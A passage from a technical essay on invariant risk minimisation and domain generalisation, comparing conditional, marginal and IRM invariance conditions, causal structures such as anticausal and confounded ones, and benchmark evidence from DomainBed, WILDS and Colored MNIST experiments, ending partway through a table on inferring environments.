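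- Y is independent of E given Φ(X). Patients with the same features are equally likely to be ill in every hospital. IRM belongs here, although it checks only the average label.
- Φ(X) is independent of E given Y. Ill patients have the same mix of features in every hospital, and so do healthy patients. This is conditional matching.
- Φ(X) is independent of E. Patients as a whole have the same mix of features in every hospital. This is marginal matching.

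Domain-adversarial training is a form of marginal matching. One network learns to predict the environment from the features, while another learns features that make this prediction fail. Doing the same separately for each label gives conditional matching.

### When the conditions conflict

Suppose half of the patients at a clinic have some sign, such as a positive test or a risky habit. Of those with the sign, 90% are ill, and of those without it, 10% are. The table shows three ways a second clinic might differ. In the first row, only 10% of its patients are ill. In the second, only 10% have the sign. In the third, something unrelated to the sign makes half of the otherwise healthy patients ill.

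| Difference at the second clinic | Share ill, among patients with the sign | Share with the sign, among ill patients | Share with the sign, among all patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| The illness causes the sign and is rarer | 90% → 50% | 90% → 90% | 50% → 18% |
| The sign causes the illness and is rarer | 90% → 90% | 90% → 50% | 50% → 10% |
| The sign causes the illness, which also has a new cause | 90% → 95% | 90% → 63% | 50% → 50% |

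The sign satisfies only conditional matching in the first row, only IRM's condition in the second and only marginal matching in the third. The first clinic's data are the same in every row, so they can't show which condition to use.

The three conditions conflict because prevalence differs between the clinics. If it were the same in both, a sign that satisfied conditional matching would also satisfy the other two conditions. When prevalence differs and there are two labels, informative features can satisfy only one of the three, unless they fully determine the label, in which case they can satisfy both IRM's condition and conditional matching.

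Enforcing the wrong condition can remove good features. If the test in the first row were never wrong, it would flag 50% of patients in one clinic and 10% in the other, so marginal matching would rule it out. Any predictor that flags the same share of patients in both clinics has error rates in the two clinics that add up to at least 40%, however good the test is. The exact IRM problem has no solution in the original first row. Even a constant feature fails, because the best constant prediction is 50% in one clinic and 10% in the other. In the second row, conditional matching would discard the risk factor, although it carries the same risk in both clinics.

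### Counterfactual invariance

Sometimes a modeller can name the thing that should not affect a prediction. For example, changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" in a review should not change the sentiment that a classifier assigns to it. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turn this kind of test into a definition. Let Z be the thing that should not matter, and let X(z) be the input that would have arisen if Z had been z. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

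f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

Unlike the environment, Z varies within a single dataset, so the method needs only one environment. However, the dataset must include Z or a proxy for it.

We never see the same review written with two different values of Z, so we can't check the definition directly. Veitch and colleagues therefore work out what the definition implies for data we can observe. These implications depend on the causal graph.

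Suppose the task is to predict a film's star rating Y from a review X, where the rating causes the text and Z is the film's genre. If fans of romantic comedies give higher ratings, praise is more common in reviews of romantic comedies. A predictor that ignores genre will still predict high ratings more often for that genre. Its predictions should be independent of genre only among reviews with the same rating, so f(X) must be independent of Z given Y.

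Suppose the task is to predict whether readers will vote a product review helpful. The text causes the votes, and Z is the review's sentiment. Perhaps people who review books are more upbeat, and people who buy books vote more often. Product type then affects both sentiment and votes, but the parts of the text that sentiment doesn't affect, such as the topic, are unrelated to sentiment. A predictor that uses only these parts should satisfy f(X) independent of Z, without conditioning on the label. Conditioning on the votes would make topic and sentiment dependent, because the votes are a collider influenced by both topic and product type.

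The right condition depends on more than the causal direction between text and label. If the association between sentiment and votes arose from how the reviews were selected, conditional matching can be right for causal data too. Both conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a predictor can satisfy the right one and still respond to changes in Z.

Veitch and colleagues also relate counterfactual invariance to performance in new environments. Suppose only the non-causal association between Y and Z changes, while P(Y) and all the causal relations stay the same. Then, with some extra assumptions for causal data, the counterfactually invariant predictor with the lowest training risk also has the lowest risk of any counterfactually invariant predictor in the new environment. A predictor that isn't counterfactually invariant may still do better. For instance, enthusiastic reviewers may write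 longer reviews that are more helpful, and a predictor that is counterfactually invariant to sentiment can't use this information even if it is useful in every environment.

### The experiments on text

Veitch and colleagues tested the theory by fine-tuning BERT, a language model, with a penalty on the distance between the distributions of its predictions for different values of Z. The marginal version of the penalty compares these distributions over all examples, and the conditional version compares them among examples with the same label.

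In the first test, the model predicted the scores of Amazon clothing reviews, which the researchers treated as anticausal. They altered the words "the" and "a" to encode a random bit Z, which matched the label 30% of the time. They then switched the bit and counted how often the predicted label changed. The conditional penalty reduced this rate to 1.4%, compared with 2.8% at best for the marginal penalty. A strong marginal penalty could also make the predictions stable, but it greatly reduced accuracy.

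The next experiment used the star rating as a stand-in for sentiment and swapped positive adjectives for negative ones. In the causal task, the model predicted whether a review was helpful, and in the anticausal task it predicted whether the product was tagged as clothing. The penalty that matched the causal structure made predictions less sensitive to the swaps in both tasks. In the anticausal task, the marginal penalty made predictions more sensitive.

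The matching penalty also gave the best accuracy when the association between sentiment and label changed. The two agreed in 30% of training reviews. When they agreed in 80% of test reviews, the ordinary model did worse than guessing on the causal task. The penalised models lost some accuracy on data like the training set because they no longer used the association.

The researchers created these associations themselves. In the causal task, they varied the threshold for "helpful" according to the star rating. The results confirm that the theory works when its assumptions hold, but provide less evidence about how often those assumptions hold in practice.

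Another test used an association that was already in the data. MNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs, labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Annotators wrote the second sentence to fit a given label, so the task is anticausal. They often used words like "not" when writing contradictions. The conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy on the combination of label and negation with the lowest accuracy, with little loss overall. The marginal penalty did not improve on ordinary training.

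### Three structures with different stable relations

Often nobody can list the factors a model should ignore. A model that screens photographs of the retina for eye disease may be affected by room lighting, worn cameras and inconsistent use of eye drops, while its developers know only which clinic each photograph came from. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (Wang and Veitch, 2022) studies this case. It assumes that these unobserved factors, Z, affect the image but not the label, that a hidden confounder links Z to the label, and that only the confounder's distribution differs between environments. It also assumes that the hidden confounder doesn't confound the label with the part of the image that Z doesn't affect.

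They prove that only three families of causal graph fit these assumptions. In each family, a different condition holds for the part of the input that Z does not affect, labelled "stable part" in the table.

| Structure | How the stable part relates to the label | Condition it satisfies |
|---|---|---|
| Anticausal | The label causes it | Conditional matching |
| Confounded-descendant | It causes the label, and the confounder acts on it | IRM's condition |
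| Confounded-outcome | It causes the label, and the confounder acts on the label | Marginal matching |

These are the three situations from the clinic example, in the same order. The condition also determines how useful the stable features are in a new environment. In the confounded-descendant structure, the best predictor based on them is the same in every environment. In the anticausal structure, only a change in the mix of labels can make that predictor less suitable. In the confounded-outcome structure, however, the relation between the stable features and the label can change arbitrarily, so a predictor can use the right features and still perform badly. This happens in the third row of the clinic table, where the risk without the sign rises from 10% to 55%.

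IRM therefore fits the confounded-descendant structure and usually has no solution in the other two. Wang and Veitch fix this for anticausal data by weighting each example by P₀(Y)/P^e(Y), where P₀ is a fixed label distribution, so that labels have the same distribution in every environment.

They tested both versions on a two-bit form of Colored MNIST with four training environments. The shape bit was wrong 25% of the time in every environment. Across environments, the colour bit was wrong 5% to 20% of the time, and the share of negative labels ranged from 10% to 90%. When the label produced the shape, ordinary IRMv1 still used colour. Its reported outputs would be right about 43% of the time in the test environment, where colour is wrong 90% of the time and the labels are balanced. The weighted version used only shape and reached the best possible accuracy, 75%.

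The result reversed when the shape produced the label and the environments differed in how common each shape was. Ordinary IRMv1 learned to use shape, while the weighted version always output 0, because weighting to balance the labels destroyed the stable relation between shape and label. For example, if 90% of the shapes in one environment are negative and 70% in another, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in both before weighting, but about 61% in the first and 72% in the second afterward.

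Developers who balance their labels before training with IRM therefore make a causal assumption, perhaps without realising it. Wang and Veitch believe this is common and often goes unreported.

A method that Huh and Baidya proposed in 2022 is in a sense the reciprocal of IRM. Instead of keeping the average label given the network's output stable, it keeps the average output given the label stable, which is a weaker form of conditional matching. Recall the two-bit problem in which IRMv1 accepted a predictor that relied on colour, with outputs a = 0.96 when both bits are 1 and b = 0.29 when only the shape bit is. If the colour bit is wrong with probability β, the average output for positive labels is

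0.9a − 0.1b − (a − b)β.

This is the same for two different values of β only if a = b, so the reciprocal condition rules out any use of colour in that family of predictors. The condition would fail in the second row of the clinic table, where ill patients at the second clinic are less likely to have the sign.

Data augmentation lets developers avoid choosing between the conditions. Suppose they could alter each picture in every way that Z could, without changing the stable part. Training a predictor to give the same output for every version of a picture would then produce the best counterfactually invariant predictor in all three structures. Adding the altered pictures to the training set without this requirement is enough only if the parts that Z affects carry no extra information about the label. Developers rarely know every relevant change, and some changes aren't safe, since recolouring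 a bird may make it look like a different species. But brightening and darkening retinal photographs should help with room lighting whichever causal direction is right.

Wang and Veitch also think causal structure explains some earlier benchmark results. In one comparison, conditional matching consistently beat marginal matching, which they attribute to the tasks being anticausal. Anyone who believes that annotators produce labels from images would dispute that the tasks are anticausal.

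### Where IRM has an advantage over ERM

Under covariate shift, P(Y|X) is already the same in every environment, so an extra invariance condition may not be needed. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* shows that ERM and IRM then approach the same predictor as the data grow, provided every environment covers the same range of inputs and the model can represent that predictor. For large classes of models, the two methods also need about the same number of examples.

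When some features are effects of the label or share a hidden cause with it, ERM can keep using them even with unlimited data. For linear and polynomial models, the paper proves that IRM comes close to the predictor that uses only the stable features. The number of examples in its bound grows as 1/ε², where ε is the squared distance from that predictor, so halving the distance takes 16 times as many examples. The number of environments needed grows roughly as the number of inputs raised to the degree of the polynomial, so a quadratic model with 100 inputs needs on the order of 10,000 environments.

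To test these predictions, the researchers made new versions of Colored MNIST:

- In the covariate-shift version, the shape determines the label without noise. The colour is random, but the researchers kept more of the images in which it matched the label.
- In the confounded version, they flipped 25% of the labels and let the colour indicate, with some errors, which labels they had flipped.
- In the hybrid version, the colour sometimes depends on the label and sometimes on the flip.

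ERM and IRM did about equally well on the covariate-shift version. IRM did better on the other two versions and on the original, in which colour is an effect of the label.

The confounded version was particularly hard. Colour by itself barely predicts the label, but it indicates when to reverse the answer suggested by the shape. In the test environment, this indication is wrong 90% of the time. An ideal ERM classifier would therefore have an error rate of 90%, while one that ignored colour would have 25%. The network trained with ERM had an error rate of about 70%. IRM reduced this to about 45%, which is only slightly better than guessing.

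These results support Eric's argument that ERM does well when annotators label consistently, at least when there is enough data. With fewer examples or incomplete coverage, the covariate shift theorem doesn't show which method is better.

### Several kinds of shift at once

A dataset can need more than one invariance condition. Satellite images, for example, vary by year and by region. Kaur and colleagues study datasets with several attributes that don't cause the label, such as a digit's colour and its angle of rotation. Each attribute may be unrelated to the label, be caused by it, share a hidden cause with it, or be associated with it because of how the data were selected.

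As with counterfactual invariance, the causal relation between the label and the attribute determines which independence condition is right. If the label causes the attribute, or selection links them, the stable features should be independent of the attribute given the label. If the label and the attribute share a hidden cause, the stable features should be independent of the attribute without conditioning. If the attribute is unrelated to the label, both conditions hold. Kaur and colleagues prove that no single condition is right for every type of shift, so a method that always enforces the same one will fail on some dataset. If the stable features are more common in some environments than others, for example because more women visit one hospital, only comparisons within each environment are valid.

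The CACM method takes the recorded attributes and the type of each relation as inputs, then applies the matching penalties. Its tests used two-class digit datasets in which the colour, the rotation or both shifted, so random guessing would get 50% accuracy.

| Test accuracy | Colour shifts | Rotation shifts | Both shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.9% | 61.9% | 25.2% |
| IRM | 50.0% | 61.2% | 39.6% |
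| Marginal matching | 29.7% | 62.2% | 24.1% |
| Conditional matching | 29.4% | 62.3% | 32.2% |
| CACM | 70.4% | 62.4% | 54.1% |

CACM did best in every column, though the methods scored almost the same when only rotation shifted. Much of its advantage when colour shifts probably comes from being given the colour of each digit. The other methods compare environments, and they get only a weak signal because colour matches the label at similar rates in the two training environments. Someone who can record the colour could also remove it from the images.

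The type of relation can be inferred from data only under special conditions. Otherwise, Kaur and colleagues say, a person has to supply it. They think this is easier than drawing the whole causal graph, since someone who knows how a hospital collects its images may know that staining methods have nothing to do with the diagnosis.

### Learning the structure from data

In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, Behnam and Wang (2026) try to remove the need to know the causal structure in advance. Their method, SaCRL, chooses among Wang and Veitch's three structures during training. It extends their 2025 method ACIA (Anti-Causal Invariant Abstractions), which learns invariant representations only for the anticausal structure. SaCRL reuses ACIA's mathematical framework, which covers both interventions that fix a variable and interventions that only change how it responds to its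 causes.

SaCRL measures how far the current features are from satisfying each condition. For this it uses the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, a measure of dependence that is zero only when two variables are independent. To condition on a third variable, it first removes what that variable predicts about the other two. This gives three violations, V₁ for conditional matching, V₂ for IRM's condition and V₃ for marginal matching. Each receives the weight

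α_k = exp(−βV_k) / the sum of exp(−βV_j) over all three conditions.

For example, if the violations are 0.02, 0.10 and 0.30, the weights are 0.66, 0.30 and 0.04 when β is 10, and about 0.98, 0.02 and 0 when β is 50. Training minimises the prediction error in the worse environments plus a penalty that is close to the smallest violation when β is large. SaCRL starts with a small β so that noisy early estimates don't decide the structure, then raises β. It reports the structure whose condition has the smallest violation at the end of training.

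Behnam and Wang state that the three structures are exhaustive under two assumptions: the learner observes only X, Y and E, and the environment acts through hidden confounders rather than directly changing the relation between X and Y. These assumptions exclude many of the shifts described earlier. For example, hospitals that grade the same scan differently directly change the relation between X and Y. The graph of the agnostic hypothesis has no arrow between X and Y. In the earlier example with errors in both copies, none of the three conditions held. Behnam and Wang accept that feedback loops and direct effects of the environment are outside the method's scope. SaCRL includes a test that can indicate when no condition fits.

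The second claim is a theorem about features that predict almost as well as possible in the training environments. It states that some of these features exactly satisfy the invariance condition that fits the causal structure, while all of them violate the conditions that don't fit it. If this were true, the condition violated least would reveal the causal structure.

I see the main difficulty in the first half of the theorem.

 

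The proof assumes that the stable features predict almost as well in training as all features together. This is false in the original Colored MNIST, where colour is the better predictor in training, so satisfying the right condition lowers accuracy.

The second half can fail on the same data. Red and green are about equally common in both training environments, so colour satisfies marginal matching even though it predicts well in training and fails in the test. Shape satisfies all three conditions, because its relation to the label and the mix of labels are the same in both environments. The theorem rules out such cases by assuming faithfulness, which means that the data contain no independences beyond those the causal graph implies, but balanced labels break this assumption.

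This makes one of the main results hard to interpret. SaCRL returned the anticausal structure in 92% of runs on Colored MNIST, which Behnam and Wang count as correct. But Wang and Veitch point out that without label shift, the two-bit version of Colored MNIST fits the confounded-descendant structure equally well. The dataset also has only two training environments, and Behnam and Wang's tests suggest that SaCRL needs at least three.

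SaCRL's accuracy in that test was 45.2%, against 27.2% for ERM and 21.3% for IRM, but random guessing would get 50%. CIRCE, which always enforces conditional matching, got only 10.3%, even though conditional matching is the condition for the structure SaCRL reported. Choosing the right condition therefore did not ensure a good predictor. Behnam and Wang suggest that CIRCE's fixed penalty was not enough to overcome the colour shortcut in the training time allowed.

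The results on structure identification are also mixed. On synthetic data with 5,000 samples, SaCRL returned the intended structure at least 95% of the time. However, the equations for the confounded-outcome data seem to describe the confounded-descendant structure instead. The environment changes the spread of the label's causes, and the label depends only on those causes, so P(Y|causes) is stable and P(causes) is unstable.

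A better test used five problems built from published causal networks, none of them anticausal. The researchers determined each problem's structure from its graph and checked it by simulation. SaCRL identified the correct structure in 75% to 95% of runs, while always giving the same answer would be right on at most three of the five problems.

Behnam and Wang ran SaCRL on real images from PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. They trained on three of the four styles at a time. SaCRL chose the confounded-descendant structure when they left out photographs or cartoons, and the anticausal structure when they left out paintings or sketches. Leaving out a style does not change how the remaining pictures got their labels, so the choice probably reflects differences between the styles more than the direction of causation. No condition held exactly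 in any of the four cases, and Behnam and Wang describe the chosen structure as the closest match rather than as identified.

SaCRL may still be useful as a flexible penalty. In a simulation where X and Y influenced each other equally, so that none of the three structures was right, it reached 73.9% accuracy against 61.2% for ERM. With a fixed, pretrained image network, it beat ERM by 2.1 points on PACS, 4.4 on VLCS and 3.1 on OfficeHome, a dataset of everyday objects. The researchers chose the strength of the penalty using accuracy in the test environments, which favours methods with a penalty to tune. SaCRL got 95.0% and ERM 95.1% when they trained the whole network in one test with photographs held out.

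## Whether invariant risk minimisation beats ordinary training on real data

SaCRL nearly tied with ERM on photographs. Such results have been common since 2020, when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four researchers who proposed IRM, began testing methods of this kind under equal conditions. For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021), they trained 58,000 networks with 14 algorithms, including ERM and IRM, and concluded that carefully tuned ERM does about as well as the alternatives. Most later comparisons on real data have had similar results, but people still dispute the reason.

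### DomainBed

Earlier papers had used different networks, datasets and ways of choosing settings, so a higher score did not necessarily come from a better algorithm. DomainBed, software by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, removes these differences. Its seven datasets include two artificial ones, Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST, which rotates digits by different angles. The other five contain real pictures: VLCS, PACS, OfficeHome, Terra Incognita (the camera-trap images of Beery and colleagues) and DomainNet, which mixes styles such as photographs and drawings.

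Each test hides one environment and trains on the rest. For every algorithm and hidden environment, the researchers tried 20 random combinations of settings, and they repeated the whole study three times. They picked the best combination in three ways:

- by accuracy on held-out images from the training environments
- by leaving out each training environment in turn and measuring accuracy on it
- by accuracy on images from the hidden environment, which they call an invalid way to benchmark but report for reference

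The table gives average accuracy over the seven datasets. CORAL, which matches the mean and covariance of features across environments, had the highest average under every rule.

| Data used to choose the settings | ERM | IRM | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments | 66.6% | 65.4% | 67.5% |
| Each training environment left out in turn | 63.2% | 62.0% | 65.0% |
| Hidden environment | 68.7% | 66.9% | 69.2% |

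IRM scored lower than ERM each time, but the gaps are only about one to two standard errors if errors on different datasets are independent. With three repetitions, they could be due to chance. Nearly all of the difference comes from DomainNet, where IRM scored 33.9% and ERM 40.9% under the first rule. On the other six datasets, their averages differ by less than 0.3 points under every rule. On the camera-trap images, the dataset most similar to the example of a cow on a beach, IRM scored 47.6% and ERM 46.1%, a difference within error.

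Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz state that no algorithm beat ERM by more than one point, but in their table CORAL was 1.8 points ahead under the second rule. They also report that no improvement over ERM was statistically significant.

The case for ERM is strong. It needs no environment labels and no penalty weight λ, and it benefits directly from better networks. Replacing an 18-layer network with a 50-layer one raised ERM's average on the five real datasets by about five points, more than any change of algorithm did. Eric's argument about consistent annotators gives a reason to expect ERM to do well, but the guarantees for IRM depend on conditions that nobody knows how to check for photographs.

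However, the scores are close partly because most of the algorithms turn into ERM when their penalty is set near zero, so a search over settings can arrive at something like ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz were also unsure that they had the right datasets. They point out that someone who wants to classify cartoons could simply collect and label a few.

### Hospitals, tables and text

WILDS is a collection of datasets with shifts that arise in practice, such as a change of hospital. One of its datasets, Camelyon17, contains images of lymph node tissue that may include tumours. In *OoD-Bench*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2022) tested 16 algorithms on Camelyon17 and six other datasets, which they sorted by two kinds of shift.

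Diversity shift involves features that occur in only one of the two environments, such as pencil lines in sketches. Correlation shift involves features that occur in both but predict different labels. If p and q are the probabilities in training and in testing, and z is a feature value that does not determine the label, then

correlation shift = ½ × the sum of √(p(z)q(z)) × |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| over all shared values z and labels y.

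In Colored MNIST, half the digits are red in both the training and test data. A red digit has the label 1 about 85% of the time in the pooled training data and 10% of the time in the test data. The formula gives a correlation shift of 0.75 for colour, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the diversity shift is zero.

On the four datasets with mostly diversity shift, including Camelyon17, IRM averaged 70.3% and ERM 70.5%. The table shows Camelyon17 and the three datasets with mostly correlation shift. CelebA contains celebrity faces, and NICO contains animals and vehicles in different settings.

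| Accuracy | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 94.7 ± 0.1% | 95.0 ± 0.4% |
| Colored MNIST | 29.9 ± 0.9% | 60.2 ± 2.4% |
| CelebA | 87.2 ± 0.6% | 85.4 ± 1.2% |
| NICO | 72.1 ± 1.6% | 73.3 ± 2.1% |

IRM's average on the three correlation-shift datasets is ten points higher than ERM's, but the whole advantage comes from Colored MNIST. IRM and ERM are within error of each other on Camelyon17 and NICO, and IRM did slightly worse on CelebA. Ye and colleagues chose the settings for Colored MNIST and CelebA using images from the test environment, so IRM had help that a developer would not normally have.

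In tabular regression tasks such as predicting weather and estimating power consumption, ERM also performs about as well as methods designed for new environments.

For text, the evidence depends on whether researchers added the shortcut or it occurred naturally. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) describes a 2021 case study of natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. In that study, IRM gained little over ERM on naturally occurring data, and its performance depended on the sample size and on how common and strong the spurious correlation was.

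*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) reports much better results for IRM with constructed shortcuts. It applies three kinds to three text datasets: shortcuts that the label generates, that share a hidden cause with the label, or that arise from selection. When the shortcut was reversed in the test data, IRM beat ERM in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On data like the training set, IRM did worse than ERM by 2.2 to 11.7 points.

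Whether IRM is the better choice depends on how often shortcuts reverse. Suppose its accuracy is 5 points lower than ERM's on familiar data and 30 points higher when the shortcut reverses. The two methods are then equally accurate overall if one input in seven comes from a reversed environment. Below that share, ERM makes fewer errors overall, but they are concentrated in the unusual cases.

### Large pretrained models

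DomainBed used networks pretrained on ImageNet. Newer models are pretrained on far larger datasets, and this has changed the scores more than any training objective has. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) trains linear classifiers on features from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. With ordinary pooled training and a large version of CLIP, average accuracy on PACS was 98.6%, compared with 85.5% for ERM in DomainBed. The paper's method, which gives the classifier information about the environment, raised the average for a medium-sized CLIP from 96.70% to 96.79%.

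There is little left to gain on PACS at that level, so a tie between algorithms is no longer very informative. The hidden environment may also be familiar to these models. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, by Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, warns that image collections from the web cover so many styles that they may already contain the test styles. They built large training sets that exclude those styles, so that the test styles would be new to the model. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, 2024) recommends starting from models pretrained without labels, or training from scratch, and testing on several hidden environments instead of one. A model pretrained without labels is still trained on the pictures, though, and the large version of DINOv2, which learned this way, reaches 96.1% on PACS.

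Pretraining has not solved domain generalisation. *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) finds that all the methods it tests struggle on test images that match poorly with what a model learned in pretraining. It is also unclear whether an invariance penalty would solve the problem. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) argues that forcing a model like CLIP to ignore all differences between environments could make it forget useful features, and proposes keeping information about those differences but separating it from classification. This objection applies most directly to marginal matching, because IRM allows features to differ between environments as long as they predict the label in the same way.

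### Whether the benchmarks contain harmful shortcuts

Defenders of invariance reply that a shortcut lowers a benchmark score only if it fails in the test environments. Suppose shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in every environment, while colour does so 85% of the time in training, so ERM relies on colour. If colour is correct 80% of the time in the test environment, ERM still beats a classifier that uses only shape. ERM does worse only when colour becomes less reliable than shape, so the shortcut will look harmless or even helpful on a benchmark without such a change.

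In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) turn this reply into a test of the benchmarks. Among many models, those with higher accuracy on familiar data usually have higher accuracy on new data too, a pattern called accuracy on the line. Some researchers took this as a sign that spurious correlations do little harm in practice. But if a model becomes more accurate on familiar data by learning a shortcut, its accuracy on new data should fall when the shortcut reverses. Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift exposes reliance on spurious features, and show that the pattern disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they checked still show the pattern, so they judge these datasets unsuitable for measuring robustness to spurious correlations.

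Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports that the audit covered datasets from both DomainBed and WILDS, and gives an example of a shortcut that could do serious harm. Chest X-rays of collapsed lungs often show a tube that doctors inserted after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube can score well on these images and miss patients who haven't been treated yet.

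A line can also appear because a benchmark averages over different kinds of image. Suppose one model gets 80% of ordinary test images right and 50% of those with a misleading background, while a second gets 95% and 45%. If the two kinds are equally common, the second model looks better overall, at 70% against 65%, but it is worse on the images that test for the shortcut. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used benchmarks for such subsets. They found some, occasionally covering more than half of the test images, in which higher accuracy on familiar data went with lower accuracy on new data. Such a search will tend to turn up a few by chance, but these subsets were large and their images had a common meaning, so chance is a less likely explanation.

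Shortcuts can break the positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, but they are not the only cause. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that noisy data together with irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation negative. A dataset that lacks the positive correlation is therefore not necessarily a good test of invariance.

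These findings weaken the evidence against IRM but provide little evidence for it. Benchmarks that can't reveal a shortcut are also unable to show that IRM removes one, and the CelebA and NICO results don't suggest that IRM beats ordinary training wherever correlation shift dominates.

*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* suggests that ERM looks hard to beat because most benchmarks are image tasks with covariate shift, where P(Y|X) does not change. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had already noted in the first version of their paper that Colored MNIST is the only one of their seven datasets in which the environment affects how images relate to labels.

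Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, propose instead that ERM does well when the training environments differ greatly from one another. Their experiments used only synthetic data. One test changes Colored MNIST so that colour is wrong 10% of the time in one training environment and 50% in the other, instead of 10% and 20%. A simpler explanation for this case is that colour is now wrong 30% of the time on average and shape only 25%, so ERM, which pools the environments, should follow shape. A larger difference between environments is not enough by itself. With error rates of 0% and 30%, they would differ more than in the original, but colour would be wrong only 15% of the time on average and ERM would follow colour again.

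For tabular data, Reddy and colleagues blame hidden confounders whose distribution changes between environments. In their example, Y rises with X inside every environment, but an unobserved confounder makes Y lower in environments where X is higher. ERM learns a falling line from the pooled data, and so do IRM and V-REx. Adding summary statistics of each environment, such as the mean of X, as inputs recovers the rising line. A better optimised IRM would not help here, because the predictor needs information about which environment each example comes from.

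### Choosing a model without test data

Another reply is that the rules for selecting models put IRM at a disadvantage. In Colored MNIST, choosing networks by their accuracy on held-out training images favours those that rely on colour.

In DomainBed, IRM's advantage over ERM on Colored MNIST depended on how the settings were chosen. The scores are averages over three tests, each holding out a different environment, and a classifier that used shape perfectly and ignored colour would score 75%. With settings chosen on the training environments, IRM scored 52.0% and ERM 51.5%. With settings chosen on the held-out environment, they scored 67.7% and 57.8%. The search had therefore produced much better IRM networks, but selection on the training environments missed them.

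Selecting models by their accuracy on a held-out training environment doesn't reliably fix this. If colour predicts the label correctly 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, it predicts better than shape in whichever one the developer holds out. This method gave IRM 40.3% accuracy on Colored MNIST, with a standard error of 4.2, against 36.7% for ERM.

The reply is correct about Colored MNIST, but it doesn't make IRM a practical method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that an algorithm without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete, and most developers can't use a rule that needs labelled test data. On the real datasets, IRM did not come out ahead even when test images were used to choose the settings. How to make these choices, including when to stop training, remains an open problem. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026)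 compares ways to choose among 51 saved versions of each network, in 540 training runs with IRM, ERM and three other algorithms.

### Memorised training data

Even if IRM's objective is sound, training can fail to achieve it, for instance because the penalty nearly vanishes once a network has memorised its training labels. With cross-entropy loss, a correct output of 10 contributes a slope of about −0.0005. If every example is like this, the squared slope is about 0.0000002, and even with the original experiment's λ of 91,257, the penalty is only 0.02. The network can reach this low penalty by using colour and memorising the exceptions.

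Wald and colleagues proved in 2022 that in a simple linear problem with many more input variables than examples, any classifier that fits all the training labels with some margin fails to be invariant. Invariance is still possible on the same data if the classifier accepts some training errors. The researchers propose learning features on one part of the data and imposing invariance on another part, which the network hasn't memorised. They tested this on simulated data and on pictures of waterbirds and landbirds with misleading backgrounds.

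*Understanding Domain Generalization* finds that several methods for generalising to new environments resist memorising wrong labels. But its experiments that added wrong labels to real datasets found no clear evidence that this resistance generally improved performance.

### Features that training never finds

A penalty can select only from features the network has already learned, which is one reason its timing matters so much.

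*Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* proposes building a varied set of features before applying any invariance method. After a first round of training, the method looks for features that work on the examples where the first ones fail. In Colored MNIST, the first round learns colour, which is misleading in 15% of the pooled training images. If these images receive as much total weight as the other 85%, colour predicts the label no better than guessing, while shape is still right 75% of the time. A second round therefore has to learn shape, and IRM can then choose between colour and shape.

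*Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* treats accuracy and invariance as competing goals and adjusts their weights during training instead of using a fixed λ. Both remedies still need rules for choosing their own settings, so neither avoids the selection problem.

If a network has already learned the useful features, changing the final classifier may be enough. Kirichenko and colleagues found in 2022 that ERM networks trained on pictures of birds had learned features of the birds as well as the backgrounds. Retraining only the last layer, on a small set of pictures with balanced backgrounds, recovered much of the accuracy on unusual combinations of bird and background.

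Suppose an idealised Colored MNIST network has one feature for shape and one for colour, which are right 75% and 85% of the time in the pooled training data. The best final layer weights them in the ratio of their log-odds, 1.10 to 1.73, so the network follows colour whenever the two disagree. Its accuracy in the test environment is 10%. If the developer retrains the final layer on images with random colours, the weight on colour falls to zero and accuracy rises to 75%, with no change to the features. But the developer has to know about the colours, or at least have data in which they are balanced. Retraining the last layer takes little computing time, but it may require many labels.

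### Missing environment labels

IRM also requires each example to be labelled with its environment, and many datasets lack these labels. In 2021, Creager and colleagues proposed inferring the environments. Their method trains an ordinary classifier, then divides the examples into groups across which this classifier is as far from invariant as possible. IRM then treats the groups as environments.

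In Colored MNIST, the ordinary classifier relies on colour, so the method tends to put images whose colour matches the label in one group and the rest in the other. Colour then predicts the label correctly 100% of the time in the first group and 0% in the second, while shape is right 75% of the time in both. Colour's accuracy differs much more between these groups than between the original environments, where it is 80% and 90%. Creager and colleagues found that their method beat IRM trained with the original environments.

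The method relies on the ordinary classifier having learned the wrong feature. Suppose shape matches the label 90% of the time and colour about 78% of the time. The classifier then learns to use shape, so the groups differ in whether shape matches the label. Shape looks completely unstable across the groups, while colour is still right about 78% of the time in both, so IRM would keep colour and discard shape.

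No cleverer way of grouping can solve this in general. Consider two pairs of equally large environments in which shape and colour make independent errors:

| | Shape is wrong | Colour is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | 25% and 25% | 10% and 20% |
| Second pair | 20% and 30% | 15% and 15% |

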